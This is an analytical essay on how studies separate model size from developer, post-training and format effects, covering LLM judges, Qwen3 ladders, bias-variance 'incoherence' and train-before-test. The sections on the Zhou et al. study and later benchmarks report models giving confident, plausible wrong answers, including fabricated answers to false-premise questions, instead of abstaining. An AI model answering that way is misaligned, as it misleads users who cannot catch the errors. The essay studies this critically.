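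### Ruling out other explanations

The developers with the most capable models might also train them in a way that encourages bold forecasts. Merrill and colleagues tested this with developer fixed effects, which limit the comparison to models from the same developer. With these effects included, ρ went from −0.51 to −0.76 for the quantities that can fall.

A lasting difference between developers therefore can't explain the trend. Fixed effects don't control for anything a developer changes between models, such as training data or methods for teaching a model to reason. A developer with only one model in the panel, such as Meta, adds no information about the trend.

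The researchers also repeated the analysis with each developer removed in turn. In the game, ρ stayed between −0.35 and −0.53. The measles result was less stable, shrinking from −0.40 to −0.20 and losing statistical significance without Mistral's three models. Those models had fairly low index values and forecast measles unusually well, but two were the same model under different names. Related models are not independent evidence, but in the game the trend was stronger (−0.68) when the researchers kept only the most capable model from each of 16 release lines.

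They then tested for the trend within single developers. Across ten OpenAI models, ρ was −0.80, and in a permutation test, randomly shuffled index values gave a correlation at least that strong less than 1% of the time. Across five Anthropic models, ρ was −0.82, but with so few models this could easily be chance (p = 0.13). The OpenAI result shows that the trend doesn't depend on combining developers.

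Merrill and colleagues argue that post-training stays roughly the same within one developer's models. This is doubtful for a series that runs from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1 and includes several models trained to reason at length. Comparing models within the series avoids differences between companies, but does not separate the effects of size, data, post-training and release date.

Some of the most capable models, including the Claude models and GPT-5.1, ran without extended reasoning in the game, which might have put them at a disadvantage. But among the 11 models that used extended reasoning, the long-range correlation was −0.56, compared with −0.42 for the whole panel. With only 11 models the estimate is uncertain (p = 0.07), but it provides no evidence that missing reasoning caused the reversal.

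### Four versions of Llama 3.1

The last step, the Llama 3.1 experiment, varied size and post-training separately. All four models ran at the same numerical precision and received the same 100 artificial epidemics and 100 straight-line series with no crash.

Base models can't reliably give percentiles on request, so the researchers gave every model a bare list of numbers to continue, drew ten continuations for each series, and calculated the CRPS from them. The table shows the errors for forecasts made 210 days ahead. A trimmed mean is an average that leaves out the most extreme series at both ends.

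| Model | Epidemics, median CRPS | Epidemics, trimmed mean CRPS | Straight lines, trimmed mean CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, base | 190 | 3,100 | 6.0 |
| 70 billion, post-trained | 230 | 1.1 million | 7.3 |
| 405 billion, base | 680 | 67,000 | 5.8 |
| 405 billion, post-trained | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.8 |

The largest averages are absurd, since the artificial epidemics take place in populations of at most one million. They come from runaway forecasts in which the numbers keep multiplying. The frequency of these failures is more informative. Post-training made the error more than ten times larger on 41% of the epidemics at 70 billion parameters and on 63% at 405 billion, but never on the straight-line series.

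This study comes closest to the scientist's question when it compares the two base models. Neither has had post-training, yet the larger one's median error is more than three times as high. Differences between developers, generations and capability indexes can't explain that gap, but Meta may have changed other things about the models along with their size.

The effect of post-training is harder to interpret because the post-trained versions differ from the base versions in instruction tuning, learning from human feedback, safety training and practice with output formats. Meta didn't release the checkpoints in between, so nobody outside the company can tell which of these made performance worse. The bare list of numbers may also have contributed, because post-training prepares a model for conversations rather than for continuing raw data. The experiment doesn't establish that size and post-training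 interact in the same way when models give percentiles, as they did in the panel.

### Small judges with an answer key

Panels of judges face the same confounds, and their results also depend heavily on the judging task. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each judge saw a question, the correct answer and a student model's solution, and decided whether the solution was correct. The questions came from eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning, and each judge made 64,824 judgements per setting.

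The best judge, Microsoft's Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters, agreed with the reference 89.55% of the time. Laddha and colleagues conclude that domain, not scale, is the decisive factor. The best judges scored 92% to 97% on mathematics but 76% to 80% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

Their results still show a size effect within most families. The table gives overall accuracy when the judges had to answer within ten tokens.

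| Family | Accuracy by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1 billion: 43%; 3 billion: 80%; 8 billion: 87% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion: 74%; 3 billion: 78%; 7 billion: 77% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion: 68%; 1.7 billion: 84%; 4 billion: 88%; 8 billion: 89%; 14 billion: 90% |
| Phi-4 | 3.8 billion: 88%; 14 billion: 90% |

In the Qwen3 family, accuracy rises by about 20 points between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, but by only two more between 4 and 14 billion. The first rise is as large as the gap between Phi-4's accuracy on its best and worst benchmarks, so the claim that domain matters more than size fits the larger judges in the panel but not the smallest ones. Model family matters too, since Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, beats the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by 11 points.

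Errors in the answer key may hide part of the effect of model size. On HellaSwag, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judges and Phi-4 all scored between 79.4% and 79.5%, and two versions of Phi-4 that reason at length reached 79.7%. Limits in common sense probably don't explain why such different judges scored so similarly, especially as they could all see the correct answer. A program decided whether each student's solution was correct, and it may have misread some of them, which would hide a better judge's advantage.

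The ranking also changed when judges scored quality instead of checking answers. On MT-Bench conversations, Phi-4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.21 with reference scores from two much larger models, which put it ninth. Phi-4-Reasoning, which has the same number of parameters but additional training in reasoning, came first with 0.57. These correlations may partly measure resemblance to the two larger models. On summaries that human experts had rated, Phi-4 came first with 0.52, and the Qwen3 judges improved steadily with size, from 0.05 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.49 at 14 billion.

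### Larger judges without an answer key

The 21 judges in *JudgeProfile* include much larger models, up to 2.8 trillion total parameters. The judges compared pairs of answers without seeing a reference answer, and the researchers checked their choices on 11,765 pairs against labels from people, AI models and benchmarks. The smallest judge, Qwen3.5-0.8B, matched the labels 47.9% of the time, and the largest, Kimi K3, matched them 72.7% of the time. These figures can't be compared with Phi-4's 89.55%, because choosing the answer that a labeller preferred is a different task from checking a solution against an answer key.

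Across all 21 judges, the rank correlation between size and accuracy, calculated from the published table, is about +0.69. Much of this correlation comes from the small models. Among the 16 judges with at least 14 billion parameters, it is only about +0.33, which in a sample this small is compatible with no relationship. For example, Qwen3.6-27B scored 71.6%, while Llama 4 Maverick, with about 15 times as many total parameters, scored 67.5%. The two models also differ in developer and generation, and Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model.

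The researchers excluded the two smallest judges, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B, from their main analysis of how much judges agree about particular qualities of an answer, such as clarity. Both judges chose the answer in the second position about 80% of the time, even after the researchers swapped the answers. Excluding them makes sense when studying agreement, because their choices depended mostly on position. But it also removes the bottom of the size range, which lowers the correlation for the size trend from +0.69 to about +0.58. A buyer would want to know that very small judges fail this way, so a study that drops them should report the trend with and without them.

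The choice of answer pairs may also favour some judges. Before comparing the judges, the researchers screened the pairs with Qwen3.5-27B, keeping those where its verdict was stable when the order of the answers was swapped. That could make the remaining pairs easier for this model and its relatives, which are among the most accurate judges of their size.

A judge in this panel may notice the relevant qualities of an answer and still have low accuracy because of how it weighs them. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed 85.9% of the time about which answer had more of a particular quality, counting only clear and stable judgements, but they often gave the qualities different weights. The researchers kept each judge's judgements of the individual qualities but learned new weights from the labels, which raised average accuracy from 66.5% to 72.0%. After this adjustment,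 Qwen3.5-9B scored 71.6%, slightly above the 70.8% that the 27-billion-parameter model from the same series scored without it.

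## Size ladders within one model family

A size ladder removes the differences between developers and generations that confound a panel. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* shows how much a ladder can hold constant and what still changes with size.

The six dense Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, use the same tokenizer and went through the same three stages of pre-training. The first stage used over 30 trillion tokens of general text, the second used about 5 trillion tokens with more science, code and reasoning, and the third used hundreds of billions of tokens of mostly long documents.

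The number of layers grows unevenly with model size. The 1.7-billion-parameter model has 28 layers, the 14-billion model has 40 and the 32-billion model has 64, so the last step, from 14 to 32 billion, adds twice as many layers as all the steps from 1.7 to 14 billion combined. The team also chose a separate learning rate and batch size for each model, so this ladder compares sizes at their predicted best settings rather than at identical ones.

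### Distillation below 32 billion parameters

The change in post-training is a more serious problem. The 32-billion-parameter model went through four stages: imitating long worked solutions, training on 3,995 problems with checkable answers, learning to answer both with and without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. Some of the rewards in the last stage came from a model trained on human preferences, and many judging benchmarks measure something close to those preferences.

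The Qwen team trained all the dense models up to 14 billion parameters by distillation instead. It first trained them to imitate responses from a larger Qwen3 model. Then the models generated their own responses, and training moved their probabilities for each token towards those of the teacher, either the 32-billion or the 235-billion-parameter model. This took a tenth of the computing time of the four-stage process, and the team reports that it gave better results than reinforcement learning.

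Distillation may therefore have brought the 14-billion model closer to the 32-billion one than size alone would have. The table is consistent with this. The first row averages the base models' scores on five tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The other rows come from *BeDiscovER* (2025), which tested how well the post-trained models, with reasoning switched on, understand the connections between parts of a text.

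| Test | 8 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models, five general tests | 64.0 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| Post-trained, first discourse dataset | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.2 |
| Post-trained, second discourse dataset | 33.1 | 37.2 | 38.0 |
| Post-trained, third discourse dataset | 23.1 | 30.6 | 31.5 |

Before post-training, going from 14 to 32 billion parameters brought a larger gain than going from 8 to 14 billion. After post-training, going from 14 to 32 billion brought a gain of less than one point on each discourse dataset. The two results come from different tests, so the smaller gain may only mean that scores on the discourse tasks stop improving with size at about 14 billion parameters. Comparing the 14 and 32 billion parameter base models on the same judging task would test this directly, but the larger one isn't public.

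A researcher can still treat the sizes up to 14 billion parameters as one ladder and report the step to 32 billion separately. When the 14- and 32-billion judges agree, their verdicts shouldn't count as two independent opinions, since the smaller model may have learned to copy the larger one.

### Qwen3 judges and MiniMax releases

In a July 2026 study, Yang and colleagues examined how replacing the judge affects a measurement. They compared upgrading to larger models within the Qwen3 family, from 1.7 to 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, with upgrading through four MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7. Two judges from other developers, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro, served as reference points.

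Besides LLMBar and PandaLM, the judges evaluated 1,997 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where users pick the answer they prefer. They also graded 200 answers to technical questions from the Judge's Verdict dataset on a three-level scale.

| Dataset | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Qwen3, 32 billion | Best judge in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
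| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Judge's Verdict | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

The 32-billion-parameter judge scored no higher than the 1.7-billion-parameter one on PandaLM and Judge's Verdict. On Judge's Verdict, it scored lower by 13 answers out of 200, and the two 95% intervals overlap widely. The best judge on that dataset agreed with the labels about as well as human annotators did (κ of 0.62, compared with 0.56 for the humans), so the labels leave little room to show an improvement.

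On PandaLM, the best judge reached a κ of 0.75, compared with 0.92 for humans. That left room for improvement, so noisy labels can't explain why the Qwen3 judges' scores stayed level as model size increased. One possible explanation is that small judges rely on cues such as fluency or length, which usually favour the better answer in ordinary pairs but not in LLMBar's.

Yang and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare neighbouring models. The test uses only the questions that exactly one of the two judges got right, and checks whether one judge was right on more of them than chance would explain. There were three upgrades in each of the two series, each tested on three datasets of answer pairs, which makes 18 tests. If no upgrade had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 60% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level.

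The researchers therefore applied Holm's correction. The smallest of the 18 p-values has to be below 0.05/18 (about 0.003), the next smallest below 0.05/17, and so on until one fails. Only two comparisons passed, both between the 1.7-billion and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judges, one on LLMBar and one on Chatbot Arena. No step between MiniMax releases was significant even without the correction, and none changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points.

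In the comparisons that showed a gain, both models learned by distillation, so the difference in post-training can't explain the gain. The 4 and 14 billion parameter models also both learned by distillation, and the step between them brought no detectable gain. The step from 14 to 32 billion is harder to interpret, because distillation could be hiding a benefit of size. Four sizes are also too few to show much about the shape of a trend.

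These results don't establish that size helps more than a new release does. Yang and colleagues didn't test the difference between the two series, and the Qwen3 series started with a judge that did no better than chance on LLMBar, which left it more room to improve.

The study also measured bias on LLMBar. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge changed its verdict on 32.0% of pairs, and the MiniMax judges changed theirs on 11.7% to 14.7%. Harmless filler text swayed the same Qwen3 judge 54.7% of the time and the MiniMax judges about 13% of the time. Across the eight judges in the two series, the correlation between accuracy and the rate of position flips was −0.96.

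Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because a judge that changes its verdict when the answers are swapped is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores 50% on those pairs. If the answers came in random order, the smallest judge, which scored 46.3% overall, was right on only about 45% of the pairs where it kept its verdict. Sensitivity to position therefore doesn't fully explain its poor performance on LLMBar.

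Yang and colleagues also let pairs of judges debate for up to three rounds. The smallest Qwen3 judge and GLM-5.1 together gained 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict. But the program counted an unreadable reply in the first round as a vote for answer A, and it didn't record how often this happened. Some of the gain may come from replies that became readable later.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

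Accuracy doesn't show whether a model makes the same mistake every time or gets a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used the Qwen3 ladder to study how the mix of these errors changes with model size. They wanted to know whether future AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically.

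Suppose a model answers the same question many times. Let a be the score of one answer, ā the average score and y the target. The distance of an answer from the target has two parts:

a − y = (a − ā) + (ā − y)

Squaring both sides gives the two squared parts and a cross term, 2(a − ā)(ā − y). The cross term disappears when averaged over all attempts, because deviations from an average always add up to zero. What remains is:

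average of (a − y)² = (ā − y)² + average of (a − ā)²

error = bias² + variance

The incoherence ratio is the share of the error that comes from variance. For a set of questions, the researchers add up the variance and the error separately before dividing:

incoherence = total variance / total error

If a model is right on 18 of 30 attempts, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, its average score is 0.6. Bias² is then 0.16, variance is 0.24, and the ratio is 0.24/0.40 = 0.6. With this right-or-wrong scoring, the ratio for a single question always equals the share of right answers. For a set of questions, it is the chance that a model would get a question right on another try after just getting it wrong. Hägele and colleagues used a related formula, based on the logarithms of probabilities, for their main multiple-choice results, and found similar patterns with squared errors.

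The researchers gave the Qwen3 models 5,700 questions from MMLU with reasoning switched on. Each model answered every question 30 times, three times with each of ten sets of example questions in the prompt. The researchers then sorted the questions into equal-sized groups by the average length of the 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning. Accuracy fell as reasoning got longer, so they treated the groups as levels of difficulty.

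Larger models were more accurate in every group, and accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions. The incoherence ratio fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest. The researchers call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. Bias shrank with size at a similar rate in all groups, but variance shrank much more slowly on hard questions.

The sorting picks out questions that were difficult for the 32-billion-parameter model in particular, which may make that model look worse on the hard group. Reasoning lengths were correlated across sizes, so this bias may be small, but using a model outside the ladder to sort the questions would avoid it. The largest model also had different post-training, which could have changed how varied its answers are.

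Hägele and colleagues repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3. On the hardest MMLU questions, the ratio tended to rise with size for Gemma 3 but not for Llama 3. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, points out that Gemma 3's ratio fell with size in four of the five difficulty groups.

### A higher ratio can come with better answers

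A rising ratio doesn't mean that answers become more erratic. The table shows two invented models.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Total error | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Incoherence ratio | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The larger model's ratio is twice as high, although its answers vary half as much and its total error is a quarter as large. The ratio rose because bias fell faster than variance.

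The LessWrong post makes this objection with a more extreme example, in which bias and variance are both tiny but variance is much larger. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that the ratio is meant to describe the remaining errors, regardless of how many there are. He reads the results as evidence that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors more coherent. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship inconsistent, which is a fair description of the results and a much weaker claim than that bigger models behave more erratically.

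Yang and colleagues had judges vote several times on the same LLMBar pairs and measured how strongly each judge's errors were correlated between votes. With right-or-wrong scoring, the incoherence ratio is accuracy × (1 − this correlation). The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges, which gives a ratio between 0.01 and 0.04. For the MiniMax judges it was 0.66 to 0.71. If their accuracy was between the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge's 68% and the best judge's 90%, their ratio was about 0.2 to 0.3. By this measure the MiniMax judges were far more incoherent, even though they were less sensitive to answer order and probably more accurate.

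Separating bias from variance is still useful because repeated sampling can reduce variance but not bias. Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, and the variance fell in proportion to group size. Voting barely helped the smallest Qwen3 judge, whose errors were almost all bias. Its accuracy on LLMBar was 46.3% with one vote and 48.2% with five. Researchers comparing judges of different sizes should therefore report bias² and variance separately, alongside the ratio.

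Reasoning length predicted the ratio better than model size did. At a given reasoning length, Qwen3 models of all sizes had nearly the same ratio. When a model reasoned for longer than it usually did on the same question, the ratio was also higher, but accuracy hardly changed. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that this may come from the questions, because longer reasoning can make more of the answer options seem plausible.

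The cleanest ladder in the study is a set of small networks that the researchers trained themselves, ranging from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters. All learned from the same data to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew. Differences in post-training can't explain this, but the task is very different from judging arguments. The networks ran without random sampling, so variance here means the spread between runs from different starting points, not between repeated answers to one question.

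### Total and active parameters on a ladder

The choice between total and active parameters also affects the order of the models on a ladder. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, has 30 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones. It ranks just below the 32-billion dense model by total parameters and just below the 4-billion one by active parameters. Its base version scores 81.4 on MMLU, close to the 14-billion base model's 81.1 and well above the 4-billion base model's 73.0, so neither ranking matches its MMLU performance.

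Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with seven sizes of Qwen3.5 in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*. Their benchmark, X-Value, has 4,750 questions and answers in 14 languages about public issues such as migration and religious freedom. A judge has to decide whether the values an answer expresses are appropriate. Two native speakers labelled each answer, and a third resolved their disagreements.

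| Total parameters | Active parameters | Accuracy | Inappropriate answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 2 billion | 52.6% | 28.1% |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 64.2% | 46.4% |
| 9 billion | 9 billion | 63.1% | 44.2% |
| 27 billion | 27 billion | 66.8% | 50.2% |
| 35 billion | 3 billion | 63.8% | 45.3% |
| 122 billion | 10 billion | 66.1% | 49.0% |
| 397 billion | 17 billion | 70.2% | 55.6% |

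Accuracy generally rises with size, entirely because larger models catch more inappropriate answers. Every model accepted about 97% of the appropriate ones. The larger judges therefore seem better at telling the two kinds apart, since judges that were only stricter would also have rejected more appropriate answers.

The published rates imply that about 65% of the answers are inappropriate, so a judge that rejected every answer would be more accurate than four of the seven models. These seven models received only a definition of appropriate values. When Qwen-3.5-Plus, a separate model in the study, also received the annotators' checklist, its accuracy rose from 69.7% to 81.5%, a gain about twice the difference between the 4- and 397-billion-parameter models. The checklist might also alter how accuracy changes with size, but Chen and colleagues tested the seven models only with the shorter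 prompt.

The labels may also favour large models. Before annotation, three large models judged every answer. Chen and colleagues accepted the annotators' work in a language only if the annotators had marked as inappropriate more than 95% of the answers that all three models rejected. This check could catch careless annotators, but it also filters out people who consistently disagree with large models.

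Chen and colleagues suggest that active parameters matter more than total parameters on this task, because the 27-billion-parameter dense model beat the 35-billion mixture model and roughly matched the 122-billion one. The evidence is weak. The rank correlation with accuracy, calculated from the table, is 0.86 for active parameters and 0.75 for total parameters, but seven models are too few to show that this difference is real. The best judge also has fewer active parameters than the 27-billion dense model, so active parameters can't be the whole explanation.

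Plotting dense and mixture-of-experts models separately avoids having to choose between total and active parameters as the measure of size. Among the three mixture-of-experts models, both counts rise together, and accuracy rises at each step. Among the four dense models, accuracy rises overall but dips by about one point between 4 and 9 billion parameters.

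## Comparing models before and after post-training at several sizes

The Qwen3 ladder confounds size with post-training. A factorial design can separate their effects by testing every size both as a base model and after post-training. The Llama 3.1 experiment with artificial epidemics used the smallest possible version of this design, with two sizes and two stages of training.

The scores in this table are invented.

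| | Base model | After post-training | Gain from post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Large model | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Gain from size | 10 points | 20 points | |

The main effect of size is the average gain from size across the two stages, (10 + 20) / 2 = 15 points. The main effect of post-training also happens to be 15 points. The interaction is the difference between the two gains from size, 20 − 10 = 10 points, so post-training helps the large model more than the small one. Someone who tested only the post-trained models would see a 20-point gain and might credit all of it to size, although size adds only 10 points to the base models.

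Post-training can also have a main effect of zero even though it changed both models, for example if it raised the small model's score by 10 points and lowered the large model's by 10. Whether there is an interaction depends on how gains are measured. Going from 50% to 60% and going from 80% to 90% are equal gains in points, but the first removes a fifth of a model's errors and the second removes half.

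### Thirty-two models and nine matched pairs

The best-known study of this kind is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*. It tested ten of OpenAI's GPT models, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve BLOOM models from the research collaboration BigScience. The newest of these models date from 2023, so the study is now partly out of date. The study examined how many mistakes the models made and whether people could predict and notice them.

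The questions came from five benchmarks: addition of numbers with up to 100 digits, anagrams of 3 to 20 letters, questions about the largest city within a given distance of another, science questions from basic to graduate level, and practical tasks such as rearranging a conference schedule. The models received each question in 15 natural wordings, which produced about 4.2 million answers. A program labelled every answer correct, incorrect or avoidant. The avoidant label covered refusals, evasions and any other output that wasn't an answer.

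The study also included two surveys. In one, participants estimated how hard the questions were, and the researchers converted these estimates to a difficulty score from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scores about 18, and a 16-letter anagram about 97. In the other, participants labelled each model answer they saw as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure.

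Nine matched pairs of base and post-trained models let researchers separate the effects of size and post-training. Six pairs consist of a BLOOM model, with 0.56 to 176 billion parameters, and its post-trained version, BLOOMz. The other three consist of a Llama 2 model, with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters, and its chat version. Both members of a pair had the same pre-training, so differences between them come from post-training. Within each family the base models differ mostly in size, since all the Llama 2 models were trained on 2 trillion tokens and all the BLOOM models on 350 to 366 billion. The GPT models have no such pairs across sizes, because the GPT-3 base models come in four sizes but every post-trained GPT model in the study either has 175 billion parameters or is of undisclosed size.

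BLOOMz models were trained on examples of many tasks, while Llama 2's chat models also learned from human feedback and had safety training, so "post-training" means something different in each family. The amount of post-training also varied among BLOOMz models. By the published token counts, the 1.1-billion-parameter model was trained on about 0.5 billion extra tokens, the 3-billion one on 8.4 billion, and the largest on about 2 billion. The largest BLOOMz also ran in a compressed 4-bit form, unlike its base version. Compression or unequal amounts of post-training could therefore explain part of any interaction between size and post-training in the BLOOMz family.

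### Difficulty, avoidance and wording

Larger and post-trained models gave more correct answers, and all models did worse on questions that people found harder. But the models still made errors at almost every level of difficulty. The exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on medium and hard questions. No LLaMA model got 60% right, even at the easiest level.

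The models avoided answering much less often after post-training, and GPT-4 almost always gave an answer. Avoidance rarely increased with difficulty, even though the models were more likely to get harder questions wrong. Human participants didn't make up for this, because they often accepted wrong answers as correct. They caught most errors only on easy additions and on anagrams across a wider range of difficulty, where answers are simple to check.

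Zhou and colleagues then plotted the results against training compute, separately for base and post-trained models, and calculated how often a model that failed did so by giving a wrong answer:

incorrect / (avoidant + incorrect)

This ratio rose strongly with compute. The share of incorrect answers rose considerably with size among base models, while after post-training it was much higher and didn't fall as models grew. An interaction appears on a graph as a difference in slope like this one.

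The researchers measured stability across wordings by calculating the chance that a question answered correctly under one wording was also answered correctly under another. They did the same for incorrect answers, averaged the two figures and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 100. A model whose successes are scattered at random across wordings scores about 0, even if it nearly always fails. Post-trained models were more stable, although some instability remained at every level of difficulty. The largest GPT-3 base model could answer some easy questions only under particular wordings. Testing with only one of the unfavourable wordings would have underrated the base model and exaggerated the benefit of post-training.

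### Whether the models became less reliable

The ratio depends heavily on what the avoidant label contains. Here are two invented models, each answering 100 questions.

| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 50 |
| Incorrect | 30 | 45 |
| Declined to answer | 5 | 5 |
| Unreadable output | 55 | 0 |
| Incorrect / (avoidant + incorrect) | 33% | 90% |
| The same, leaving out unreadable output | 86% | 90% |
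| Share of the answers given that are wrong | 75% | 47% |

Both versions of this model declined exactly five questions, although post-training seems to make it reckless. Nearly all the change in the ratio comes from a drop in unreadable output. The post-trained model also gives fewer wrong answers, so someone who acts on its answers is better off with it.

The real base models resembled this one. Zhou and colleagues write that base models tended to produce output that nobody could interpret as an answer, while post-trained models gave plausible wrong answers. They also found that when post-trained models avoided answering, they more often admitted that they didn't know. They call this a positive trend, but say that it was inconsistent and too small to make up for the overall drop in avoidance.

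The study's measure makes sense for users, because a plausible wrong answer can do harm, while gibberish is easy to recognise as a failure. But the study counts both correct and avoidant answers as "prudent", and that label doesn't fit a base model's rambling. The evidence supports the claim that post-training turned many obvious failures into failures that people miss, which is narrower than the claim in the title. It doesn't show that larger models lost an ability to recognise their limits, because the small base models mostly hadn't shown that ability.

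Reasoning that reaches no conclusion is easy enough to record separately from blank responses, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) does in its test of 15 models on statistics. Gemini 2.0 left 20.5% of the multiple-choice questions blank, and under the 2024 labels all of these blanks would have counted as prudence.

Outside experts raised other objections when the study came out. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), Andreas Kaltenbrunner doubted that many people use language models for anagrams or addition. Pablo Haya Coll pointed out that the journal had received the paper in June 2023, before OpenAI released its o1 models, which reason at length before they answer. He tried o1-preview by hand on the paper's example prompts and saw a significant improvement on those GPT-4 had failed.

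Zhou and colleagues published their own informal checks of o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In one, o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On hard questions, taken from the most difficult 1%, the o1 models sometimes worked for more than 100 seconds and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The researchers describe these examples as anecdotal. The examples prove that the failures still happened, but neither they nor Haya Coll's test can show how often.

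Later studies haven't repeated the paired design, but they bear on its findings. Models still rarely abstain. In *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), the leading models answered 65% to 68% of questions about Islamic law correctly and abstained on fewer than 4%. They were wrong on fewer than 15%, compared with 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-120B. In the 2024 study, by contrast, wrong answers didn't become rarer with scale. But *IslamicLegalBench* compares a panel of different models, so it can't show whether size or training made the difference.

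Most wrong answers also still sound confident. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models hedged, with words such as "probably", in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of correct ones. More than a third of the hedged answers were correct, so a hedge is only a weak sign that an answer is wrong.

Models of similar size can differ greatly in how readily they abstain. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examines a small model that runs on users' own devices. Given 110 questions with a false premise, such as that something nonexistent is real, the model made up an answer 69.1% of the time, at least 42 percentage points more often than any of the comparable small models. A gap this large suggests that training choices affect abstention a great deal, so differences in training could easily be mistaken for an effect of size.

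### Training every model on the task before testing

Counting unreadable output separately makes the labels more accurate, but the base model may still be at a disadvantage. It may fail questions that it could answer in a more familiar format. One remedy, called train-before-test, is to give every model the same training before the test.

The idea comes from Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, some trained before November 2023 and some after. Around then, developers had begun to mention adding instructions and question-and-answer material to pre-training. This isn't cheating, because the models don't see the test questions, but it gives newer models more practice. The researchers fitted this formula to the scores:

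A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is training compute, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and c marks the compute at which models start to beat guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. That lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then trained every model on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Both leads shrank to about half a percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

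To check this explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the extra practice only to copies of the older models. The copies gained a lead much like that of the newer models, and it disappeared once all the models had the same practice. They also tested the effect of changing only the format of two benchmarks. Newer models had no detectable lead when each model was scored by which answer it rated the most likely continuation of the text. They led by 11 to 12 points when the models were given the same questions with the options listed and had to pick one.

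This matters for judges because a request to choose answer A or answer B is a multiple-choice question, so some of what looks like better judgement in a larger or newer model could be skill with the format. Practice also lets smaller models beat guessing. Before the extra training, older models needed about 10²² operations of training compute to do so on MMLU, roughly the scale of the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After 64,000 practice examples, the threshold was near the Pythia model with 410 million. Flat scores among small models may therefore reflect lack of practice, and a researcher who attributes them to lack of ability could mistake a steady rise with scale for a sudden jump.

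### What happens to the rankings

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the procedure to 61 base and instruction-tuned models and 24 benchmarks. They trained a separate copy of every model for every benchmark, 1,464 in all. They then measured how well the benchmarks agreed on the order of the models using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.52 means that two benchmarks agree on 76% of pairs, and a τ of 0.76 means they agree on 88%.

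| Models compared | Average τ, tested directly | Average τ, after equal training |
|---|---|---|
| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Qwen models | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Pythia models | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Models with 9 to 10 billion parameters | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. Showing the models five worked examples in the prompt, which takes much less compute than training them, raised the average τ only to 0.61.

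Most of the remaining agreement between benchmarks seems to come from scale. The Pythia models, which differ in little besides size, rank in nearly the same order on every benchmark, but the order of similarly sized models still varies from one benchmark to another. This agreement helps scientists who want to study size, but it is little help to a company choosing between two 7-billion-parameter models.

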